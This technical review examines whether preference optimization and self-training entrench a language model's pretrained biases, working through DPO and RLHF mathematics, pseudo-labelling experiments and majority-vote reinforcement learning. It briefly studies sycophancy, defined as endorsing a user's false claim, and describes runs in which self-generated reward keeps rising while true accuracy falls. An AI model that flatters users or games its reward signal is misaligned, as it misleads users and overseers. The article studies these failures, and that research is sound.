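# Can preference optimization that rewards existing beliefs entrench pretrained biases and sycophancy?

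## Preference optimization and what a model already believes

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes that answer more probable relative to the other. By this late stage of its development, the model has learned from trillions of words of text and leans one way or another on most questions, sometimes wrongly. It may also lean towards agreeing with whoever is asking. Training on comparisons could correct these leanings or strengthen them. There is some reason to suspect it strengthens them, because some versions give more weight to comparisons that the model already ranks correctly, and others let the model supply its own labels.

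Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a model gives the wrong one 60 per cent of the time before preference training. Training might lower that rate to 10 per cent, leave it unchanged, or raise it to 90 per cent. A rise could mean that the labels favoured the wrong answer, or that training amplified the model's existing bias towards it. Better labels would fix the first problem but might do little about the second.

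### The path to a preference pair

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, concentrates on code, mathematics and question answering, and a third stage accustoms the model to long documents. The result is the base model. The developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data, so the base model is not purely a reflection of human writing.

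Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows, in which the model imitates example answers. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the examples were about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training then uses about 200,000 pairs, each made of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic check of correctness (RLVR). One set of models in the same family goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Where SFT does come first, preference training starts from the SFT model's leanings, some of which may come from the teacher models whose answers it imitated.

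In the classic procedure, the SFT model writes both answers and human labellers choose between them, but this is no longer typical. Lambert reports in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that a strong model labels most current preference data. Olmo 3's training relied on the contrast between the sources of the two answers. With this approach, the chosen answer can come from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model.

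### From labels to a loss

To learn from such pairs, one needs an account of where the labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and makes the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

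The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 0.2 raises the higher-rewarded answer's chance to about 55 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88 per cent. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the labels show which answer is better but not whether either is good. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats this preference model as a local approximation, because real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, the raters' instructions and their disagreements about values.

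In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs by making $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ small on average, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. They then train the language model to earn high reward without moving far from its starting point. For each prompt the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

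Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers drawn from that model. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers drawn. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference model.

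This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the remaining expression over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove the formula, we call the right-hand side $q$ and move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q) + \beta\log Z(x)$, where the last term does not depend on $\pi$. Since the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = q$, the best $\pi$ is $q$.

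So the new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its reference, while a small one concentrates it on the highest-scoring answers. Either way the prior, meaning the probabilities from before this stage, stays in the formula as a factor. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, combine the solution with the Bradley–Terry model to obtain the odds between two answers:

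$$\frac{\pi^*(y_a\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_a$ to $y_b$.

In the 60 to 40 case, the odds for the wrong answer start at 1.5. If raters split evenly, the last factor is one and the wrong answer stays at 60 per cent. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and 55 per cent of raters prefer the right answer, the wrong one falls to about 17 per cent. If 55 per cent prefer the wrong answer instead, it rises to about 92 per cent, so a narrow majority among raters has become near-unanimity in the model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), which uses $\beta$ for the inverse quantity, also points out this danger. With $\beta$ at 1, a 55 per cent majority for the right answer only lowers the wrong one to 55 per cent, so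 the wrong answer is still more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters) in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss:

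$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ is an answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, and the average is now over the preference pairs. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is an answer's implicit reward, and their difference is the pair's margin. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin, and computing the loss takes only four log-probabilities per pair. That simplicity made DPO popular. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models that used it, but considers it a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

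The worked figures rest on two assumptions that usually fail in real training. The first is that the model can represent any distribution over answers, which the exact solution requires, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so an update that raises one answer also moves others. The second is that the true share $\alpha$ is known, but Chen and colleagues note that most datasets hold only a single rater's vote or the majority verdict. If a pair always appears with the same label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum at any finite margin, so the result depends on how long training runs and on what the model learns from the other pairs. The 17 and the 92 per cent are best read as a baseline, with other mechanisms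 appearing as departures from it.

### Likelihood, implicit reward and judgement

"Belief" is shorthand here, and research on preference training attaches it to quantities that can point in different directions.

The simplest is likelihood, the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ of producing an answer. In the example, the likelihoods are the 60 and the 40. Likelihood governs what users see, but it reflects habits of wording as well as correctness. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" may answer a medical question equally well, yet the more common phrase gets the higher probability. Long answers also have lower likelihoods than short ones because each additional token multiplies the total by another probability below one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) adjusts for length by averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens.

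Implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of preference training. An unlikely answer can therefore have a high implicit reward if it was even less likely at the start. Zhao writes that the DPO margin concerns improvement "beyond what the reference already believed".

A model can also grade a proposed answer to a question. Its grade is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, reserve the word "belief" for this probability. They give a case where a model's grades should differ from its likelihood of generating each answer. When asked for an example of a noble gas, a model can reasonably say helium far more often than oganesson, but it should grade both as correct. *The Future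 of Facts* (2026) separates errors in the same way. Answering "London" when asked for the capital of France is a failure of generation, while accepting a user's statement that the capital is London is a failure of verification, which is associated with sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's view at the expense of accuracy. A grade is still an output and may not match what the network encodes, so Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compares models' verdicts with those of probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal states.

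The model in the example might therefore give the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and still grade the right one as correct when shown both. If it labelled its own training data, its grading would determine the labels, and training on them would change how likely it was to give each answer.

At the first step of DPO, implicit reward does not reflect which response is more likely under the model. The model in training is still identical to its reference, so every ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals one, and every implicit reward and margin is zero. The loss on each pair is therefore $\log 2$, whatever the model's prior. Researchers often call a pair easy if the model already ranks the two responses as the label does, and hard if it ranks them the other way. When the label favours the right answer, the 60 to 40 question starts as a hard pair by likelihood but a tie by implicit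 reward.

The rankings by implicit reward and by likelihood can continue to disagree during training. Suppose training lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 60 to 55 per cent and raises that of the right answer from 40 to 45. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is now about +0.02, so the model ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, though it still gives the wrong answer more often than not. On another pair, the model might start out favouring the chosen answer 80 to 20 and slip to 70 to 30. The margin is then about −0.05, which counts as a misranking, although the chosen answer is still much more likely. A claim that a loss favours what a model already ranks correctly is therefore unclear unless it specifies which ranking it means. The loss of Meng and colleagues drops the reference model and uses average log-probability as the reward, so the prior does enter its margin from the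 first step.

### Four things that can happen to a bias

Take the lean towards the wrong answer as the bias. Its possible fates under preference training are these:

| Outcome | What happens to the 60 per cent | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | It falls | The labels favour the right answer |
| Preserved | It stays close to 60 | The labels are evenly split, or a large $\beta$ permits little change |
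| Amplified by the labels | It rises | The labels favour the wrong answer |
| Entrenched | It rises without support from the labels, rises further than they warrant, or yields less to contrary labels than an unbiased model would | The model already held the bias |

Amplification and entrenchment can look identical in a single model measured before and after training. The odds formula suggests a way to separate them. In log form, the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The added term depends on the labels and $\beta$ but not on the prior. So if only the labels cause the change, two models with opposite leans should shift by the same amount in log-odds when they train on the same pairs. Entrenchment would appear as a shift that depends on the starting point and is larger when the labels agree with the lean than when they oppose it. A bias that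 merely outlasts weak contrary labels, as in the case with $\beta$ at 1, is not entrenchment, because the penalty fully explains why it survives.

The comparison between models has to use log-odds. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and 55 per cent of raters preferring the wrong answer, a model that starts with a 60 per cent probability of giving that answer ends at 92 per cent, and one that starts at 40 per cent ends at 83 per cent. The second gains 43 percentage points and the first only 32, even though the log-odds rise by the same amount in both.

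Two published designs come close to this test. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses cross-tuning, which trains each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets and repeats the runs with different random seeds. Models that share a dataset should end up alike if a bias comes from the tuning data, while each base model should keep its pattern across datasets if the bias comes from pretraining. The datasets contain example answers rather than preference pairs, but the same reasoning applies to preference pairs. Dierking and colleagues keep the starting model fixed and reverse the labels, training one copy towards each pole of a value dimension such as individualism against collectivism. If training entrenches existing leanings, the copy trained towards the model's original leaning should move further than the copy trained against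 it.

Two base models differ in much more than the lean under study, so a difference between their results may have another cause. Reversing the labels avoids that problem, but one pole may be easier to learn for other reasons, such as simpler wording. A firmer test would give several versions of one model different starting leans, then train them all towards the same pole. If a model labels its own data, changing its lean also changes the labels, so the experimenter would have to record one version's labels and train all the others on them.

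## How self-training reinforces a model's own mistakes

When a model labels its own training data, training on those labels can strengthen the biases that produced them. Researchers studied this loop in image classifiers before language models. Image benchmarks are well suited to studying it because every image already has a correct label. An experimenter can hide most of the labels, let the classifier supply its own, and count how many are wrong.

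### Pseudo-labelling step by step

CIFAR-10, one of these benchmarks, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, ships and planes among them. Suppose only 500 pictures come with their true labels. Pseudo-labelling, which Dong-Hyun Lee introduced for deep networks in 2013, makes use of the other 49,500:

1. Train a classifier on the 500 labelled pictures.
2. Run it on the rest, so that each picture gets a probability for each of the ten classes.
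3. Keep the pictures whose top probability passes a threshold, often 0.95, and treat the top class as the label. This is the pseudo-label.
4. Train on the true labels and pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2.

FixMatch, a widely used version from 2020, repeats this cycle at every update instead of after a full training run. It makes a lightly altered copy $u$ of each picture, for instance by flipping it, and a heavily altered copy $u'$. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, give its loss on an unlabelled picture as

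$$\mathcal{L}_u = \mathbb{1}\big[\max_c p(c\mid u)\ge\tau\big]\cdot\big(-\log p(\hat y\mid u')\big)$$

Here $p(c\mid u)$ is the probability of class $c$, $\hat y$ is the top class for the light copy, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The first factor is one if the top probability reaches the threshold and zero otherwise. The expression does not include the true class.

### From 60 per cent to certainty

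Pseudo-labelling has a continuous relative, entropy minimization, which Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2004. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, and probability $p$ for the first, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is highest when $p$ is one half and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, so adding it to the loss for every unlabelled picture pushes predictions towards certainty. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that pseudo-labelling has the same effect, but only on pictures that already pass the confidence threshold.

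A short calculation gives the direction of the push. Let $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds. The slope of $H$ with respect to $p$ is $-z$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so a training step of size $\eta$ changes the log-odds by

$$\Delta z = \eta\,p(1-p)\,z$$

The change always has the same sign as $z$. Suppose the network gives a picture a 0.6 probability of being a ship. With $\eta=1$, the probability rises to 0.62 after one step, 0.75 after five and 0.90 after ten, and continues towards 1. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.10 after ten steps and continues towards 0. Both happen whether or not the picture shows a ship.

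When a model trains itself on a single picture in isolation, its top class never changes, so errors become more confident but not more numerous. With many pictures, training can both create and correct errors, because the network's parameters are shared and an update on one picture also changes the predictions for similar ones.

Pseudo-labels push a prediction harder than entropy minimization does. If a model gives "ship" a probability of 0.6 and "ship" becomes the label, the first step raises the log-odds by $\eta(1-p)$, or 0.4 with $\eta = 1$, against about 0.1 under entropy minimization. The step is larger because the label rounds 0.6 up to 1. If the target were the model's own 60 and 40 per cent, it would equal the prediction and the step would be zero. Training a language model on the majority vote among its own answers involves the same rounding.

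True labels work against this reinforcement but can be too few to stop it. Suppose a network cannot tell apart a group of pictures, all of planes, and gives each a 60 per cent probability of being a ship. It therefore pseudo-labels them all "ship". If 84 per cent of the group's training labels are pseudo-labels and 16 per cent are true, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of "ship" is 84 per cent. Training then raises the error from 60 to 84 per cent, even though every true label is "plane". A network that started at 40 per cent would pseudo-label the same pictures "plane" and end near zero. This is entrenchment in the strict sense, since the true labels are the same in both cases and only the starting point differs. In this simplified setting, the error corrects itself only if true labels make up more than half of the total.

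### Confirmation bias in deep networks

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) documented what happens when a deep network trains on its own wrong predictions. The network grows more confident in them and becomes "a model that will tend to resist new changes". They call this confirmation bias, a term introduced in earlier work.

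The experiments used the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (pictures of digits) and a subset of ImageNet. On the CIFAR sets, a 13-layer network trained on the labelled pictures for ten passes, then on all the pictures for up to 400 passes, with pseudo-labels updated after each pass. The method used no confidence threshold and stored the full list of class probabilities instead of rounding them to a single class. An entropy term in the loss sharpened the network's predictions, and another term discouraged it from putting every picture in one class.

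The authors then tried two remedies. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which makes the network less confident. The other remedy puts at least 16 true labels in every batch of 100 pictures. With only 500 true labels in the whole dataset, an ordinary batch contains about one, and the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. The validation errors, in per cent, were as follows:

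| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
| With mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| With both | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

When true labels were scarce, the unaided method seems to have been worse than no self-training. A network trained on the 500 true labels alone had a test error of 43.6 per cent, though it also had stronger data augmentation. Putting more true labels in each batch did not always help. Eight worked about as well as 16, but 64 raised the error to 19.4 per cent, presumably because the network saw the same few pictures too often. How well the remedies worked also depended on the architecture. With both remedies, a different network, Wide ResNet-28-2, still had an error of 29.5 per cent, which dropout and further augmentation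 reduced to 10.9 per cent.

High error alone could mean that the network had learned too little. More direct evidence comes from the network's certainty on the pictures it got wrong, measured by how far its probabilities were from uniform. This certainty rose sharply during training, and both remedies reduced it. But the set of wrong pictures changes during training, so part of the rise may come from the network correcting its easier mistakes. The measure also does not separate errors present after the first ten passes from those that appeared later.

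### Early errors and drift towards favoured classes

If confirmation bias works as described, better labels should help most at the beginning of training. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, tested this on a toy problem with points in two interlocking crescents. For five passes through the data, they replaced the usual pseudo-labels with better ones, partly derived from clustering, starting either at the beginning of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Averaged over 20 experiments, the earliest replacement helped most. Without it, and with only two true labels per class, training only slightly corrected wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 of 200 updates. But wrong labels are also most common early on, so an early replacement removes more of them. The experiment therefore supports the importance of a good start, but does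 not show that a given mistake becomes harder to undo with time.

Mistakes also tend to favour particular classes. Wang and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four true labels per class. The pseudo-labels were unevenly distributed among the classes, even though both the labelled and unlabelled pictures were evenly divided. For example, the model labelled many ships as planes. The imbalance was largest early in training and persisted. They write that a wrong label on a confusing picture is "almost impossible to be self-corrected". Their plots average the predictions over all pictures, so they are good evidence that the imbalance lasts but weaker evidence about whether individual wrong labels get corrected.

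A model can be biased toward some classes before self-training begins. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, assigned more than 3,500 ImageNet pictures to one class, three times the true number. To counter such biases, Wang and colleagues subtract $\lambda\log\hat p$ from the network's class scores before choosing pseudo-labels, where $\hat p$ is a running average of the network's predictions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. When $\lambda$ is 1, this amounts to dividing each class's probability by its running average. On CIFAR-10, the pseudo-labels ended up nearly balanced across classes.

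Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, analyze how training on one wrong label changes a network's predictions for other pictures. When the network is updated on one picture, the effect on its prediction for a second is approximately the product of three factors: the current prediction for the second picture, the similarity of the network's responses to the two pictures, and the gap between label and prediction on the first. A wrong pseudo-label changes the gap, and the error spreads to pictures that produce similar responses in the network. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, repeated updates on a wrong pseudo-label lowered the probability of the right answer for a picture of a 4. When some digits were much more common than others, the network drifted towards the most common one even if the pseudo-label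 was right.

The same study measured the drift with a picture of a single solid colour, which contains no evidence for any class. On a version of CIFAR-10 where the largest class had 100 times as many pictures as the smallest, the network's predictions for this picture came to match the class frequencies in the training data.

Self-trained models do not always drift towards common classes. In *The Rich Get Richer* (2021), five CIFAR-10 classes had 20 true labels each and the other five had 10. Accuracy fell on two of the weaker classes under one self-training method and on four under another, but it did not always fall when labels were more plentiful or better balanced.

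Even correct pseudo-labels can narrow what a classifier learns. In *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) built a digit dataset in which most pictures of each digit were near-copies of one another. A larger share of the pseudo-labels that passed FixMatch's threshold were correct than on ordinary digits, yet test accuracy levelled off lower because the network kept training on forms it had already learned. FixMatch still beat training on the 250 true labels alone, with 85.1 per cent accuracy against 67.8. On another dataset, where half the digits were rare, it made almost no difference (69.0 against 68.9). Choosing the 250 labelled pictures to cover the range of the data, instead of at random, raised FixMatch's accuracy there to 90.3 per cent.

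### When self-training helps

A confidence threshold works as intended if confidence tracks correctness. *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) defines a calibrated model as one whose top probability equals its chance of being right. With perfect calibration, a threshold of 0.95 would let through at most 5 per cent wrong labels on average, but deep networks tend to be overconfident. Gilhuber and colleagues also tested a dataset made mostly of ambiguous digits. With up to 200 true labels, over 40 per cent of the pseudo-labels above the threshold were wrong. With 250, FixMatch reached 71.3 per cent accuracy, against 82.3 per cent for training on the true labels alone. In image segmentation, where every pixel needs a label, *When Confidence Fails* (2025) found that threshold methods accepted more false labels as true labels became scarcer. Confidence is therefore least reliable when true labels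 are scarce, which is also when self-training is attractive.

Accurate labels explain why self-training might do no harm, but not how a student can become better than the model that labelled its data. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that it can if wrong labels are a minority with mostly correct neighbours. Two pictures are neighbours if small alterations can make them coincide. The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class be wrong, and that any small set of pictures from a class have neighbours amounting to more than three times its own size. It also assumes that training penalizes the student for treating altered copies of a picture differently. The best student then satisfies

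$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher error} \;+\; \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is small if pictures from different classes are rarely neighbours. The number $c$ is the smaller of two quantities: the expansion factor, meaning how many times larger the neighbourhoods are, and one divided by the worst class's share of wrong labels. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong in every class and the expansion factor is at least 10, then $c$ is 10 and the student's error is at most about 2.2 per cent, plus the term in $\mu$. As the share of wrong labels approaches a third, the guaranteed improvement shrinks to nothing.

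The student improves because it must label similar examples alike. When a wrong label is surrounded by right ones, fitting it would mean mislabelling its neighbours, so the student tends to correct it. This argument fails for systematic errors. If a network mislabels every ship photographed from one angle, and those pictures resemble each other but no other ships, there are no correctly labelled neighbours to correct the mistake.

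Experiments with repeated rounds of self-training are consistent with this. In *Enhancing Self-Training Methods*, Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023) had a teacher label the data, trained a student on the result, and used that student as the next teacher. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 83.7 per cent for the first teacher to 86.9 for the best of three rounds. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 63.9 per cent for the first teacher to 62.2 for the best student, or 59.2 with rounded labels. The theorem offers no guarantee in the second case, because the first teacher was wrong more than a third of the time, but it doesn't predict failure either. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 65.9 per cent when each student started from an earlier model's parameters instead of from scratch.

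In one experiment, sharpening a model's predictions helped even where those predictions were wrong. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) used entropy minimization to adapt a pretrained classifier to new pictures, keeping only the pictures that the classifier got wrong at the start. Accuracy on separate pictures still rose by 10.50 per cent, compared with 12.38 per cent when all the pictures were kept. Updates on misclassified pictures can evidently improve features that other pictures share. The classifier had already been extensively pretrained, so the result may not apply to a network that starts from a few hundred labels.

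### Thresholds as a preference for easy examples

Because a pseudo-label is always the model's own top choice, every pseudo-labelled picture is easy in the sense that the model already ranks the classes as the label does. A threshold narrows the selection to the easiest, with a weight of one above the line and zero below it. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *CLS*, replace the step with a gradual weight:

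$$w = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\log C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a 99 to 1 prediction gets a weight of 0.92 and a 55 to 45 prediction gets 0.007. Added to FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 true labels, this weighting raised average accuracy from 88.3 to 89.9 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

Emphasis on easy examples began as a defence against confirmation bias, and it does keep out many wrong labels, but it also biases which examples are selected. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) notes that a fixed threshold draws more pseudo-labels from groups that are easy to classify, and Wang and colleagues found that a stricter threshold for CLIP could make the class imbalance worse.

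Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured how close the pictures discarded by a threshold were to a class boundary. For each CIFAR-100 picture, they divided its distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class, so a value near one means the picture is close to a boundary. Halfway through a FixMatch run, the median was 0.425 for accepted pictures and 0.985 for rejected ones. The threshold was therefore discarding the pictures most informative about where one class ends and another begins.

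With one training method, reusing some of the rejected examples with their original pseudo-labels raised the error from 39.6 to 44.5 per cent. When an auxiliary network corrected the labels first, the error was 38.0 per cent. Correction reduced the error in all 30 combinations of method and dataset tested, so these hard examples were useful once their labels no longer came directly from the model's first guess.

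### Labels that can contradict the model

Several other remedies bring in information from outside the network's current predictions. Yao and colleagues train two networks from different starting points and have each pass its confident labels to the other, so that one network's errors may conflict with the other's predictions. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) is part of a line of work that uses the true labels to estimate the bias in the pseudo-labels and correct the loss for it.

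Ordinary preference training has such information from the start, because its labels come from outside the model and can contradict what the model already favours. In the earlier 60 to 40 example, a pseudo-label would mark the wrong answer as correct, while a preference label can mark it as rejected. In the ideal solution for DPO, labels shift the log-odds by an amount that does not depend on the prior, whereas under entropy minimization the prior alone determines the direction of the shift. The classifier results therefore do not show that preference optimization entrenches what a model already favours.

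Findings about self-training become more relevant to preference optimization as the preference labels become less independent of the model or have less influence on its training. A judge model that shares the trained model's biases will seldom produce labels that go against them. A loss such as FocalPO, a variant of DPO, keeps the labels that disagree with the model but reduces their effect by giving less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly.

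## Language models trained on their own judgements

A language model can supply its own training signal in two main ways. On questions with short final answers, such as mathematics problems, developers can sample several solutions and reward those that reach the most common answer. Open-ended requests have no short final answers to count, so the model can instead grade its own responses, and developers use the grades to select the chosen response in each preference pair. Both are forms of pseudo-labelling, but a pretrained language model already answers many of the questions correctly, so its labels start out better than those of a classifier trained on a few hundred pictures.

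### Rewarding the most common answer

In majority voting, the model writes several solutions to a problem, often eight. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect on the model's answers. In the exact solution for reward training given earlier, each answer's old probability gets multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solutions that end in the majority answer therefore gain a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$, and all the others a factor of one. If $p$ is the majority answer's share before a round, its share at the round's optimum is

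$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the most common answer has a share of 0.40 and $\beta$ is 1. One round multiplies its odds by 2.72, from 0.67 to 1.81, which raises its share to 0.64. Two more rounds raise it to 0.83 and then 0.93. If that answer is wrong and the right one started at 0.35, the right one falls to 0.04 after three rounds. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so two models with opposite leans on the same question would move in opposite directions, which is entrenchment in the sense used here.

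Real training takes a single gradient step per round and covers only part of the distance to the optimum. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share still converges to 1 if the same answer wins the vote in every round and every update makes some minimum amount of progress. When each update reaches its optimum, the share left to all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, and with partial steps it shrinks more slowly. In the limit, the model gives only solutions that end in the initial majority answer, and their relative proportions are the same as at the start.

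As a check, training was run on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to more than 98 per cent within 50 steps. The first assumption is less likely to hold with eight samples. If a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the less likely answer wins about 29 per cent of eight-sample votes when ties are settled by a coin toss.

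The theorem also relies on each round penalizing distance from the model at the start of that round, which lets the multiplications accumulate. If the reference stayed frozen at the original model, the majority answer's share in the example would settle at 0.64 with $\beta=1$. Freezing the reference would be a safeguard at that setting but almost none at $\beta=0.1$, where the optimum of a single round already puts the share above 0.999.

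The theorem explains how voting can help. Suppose a model's single samples are right half the time but its votes are right on 70 per cent of problems. Sharpening would raise its accuracy to 70 per cent without teaching it any new answers. As long as the theorem's assumptions hold, accuracy also could not drop far below 70 per cent, because the answer that originally won the vote on each problem would keep winning.

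### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true answers. Early in training, the majority-vote run matched or exceeded the true-answer run on three competition benchmarks. Its reward then kept rising while its benchmark accuracy fell, and the rewards agreed less and less with the true answers. They also varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and performance eventually degraded in nearly all combinations. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

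Training failed in different ways depending on the reward. Rewarding a solution's total probability led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting degraded more gradually.

The starting model mattered too. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, but for a Qwen model of the same size already fine-tuned on reasoning, more than 80 per cent of the rewards stayed correct. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

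To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 passes each. These runs rewarded confident solutions instead of majority answers. The researchers then checked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always taking the most likely next token. This answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model grew more confident in the answer it already gave. Whether training pushed the model toward right or wrong answers depended largely on whether its most confident sample was usually correct.

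In a further experiment, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of six problems where the most confident sample was mostly wrong. Surprisingly, two unseen problems went from wrong to right, even as the copies became more confident in their wrong answers on the training problems. Self-training had already corrected these two problems in the earlier experiment, so the model was well placed to answer them once sharpened. The result shows that sharpening can spread between problems, but not that it usually improves answers to unseen ones.

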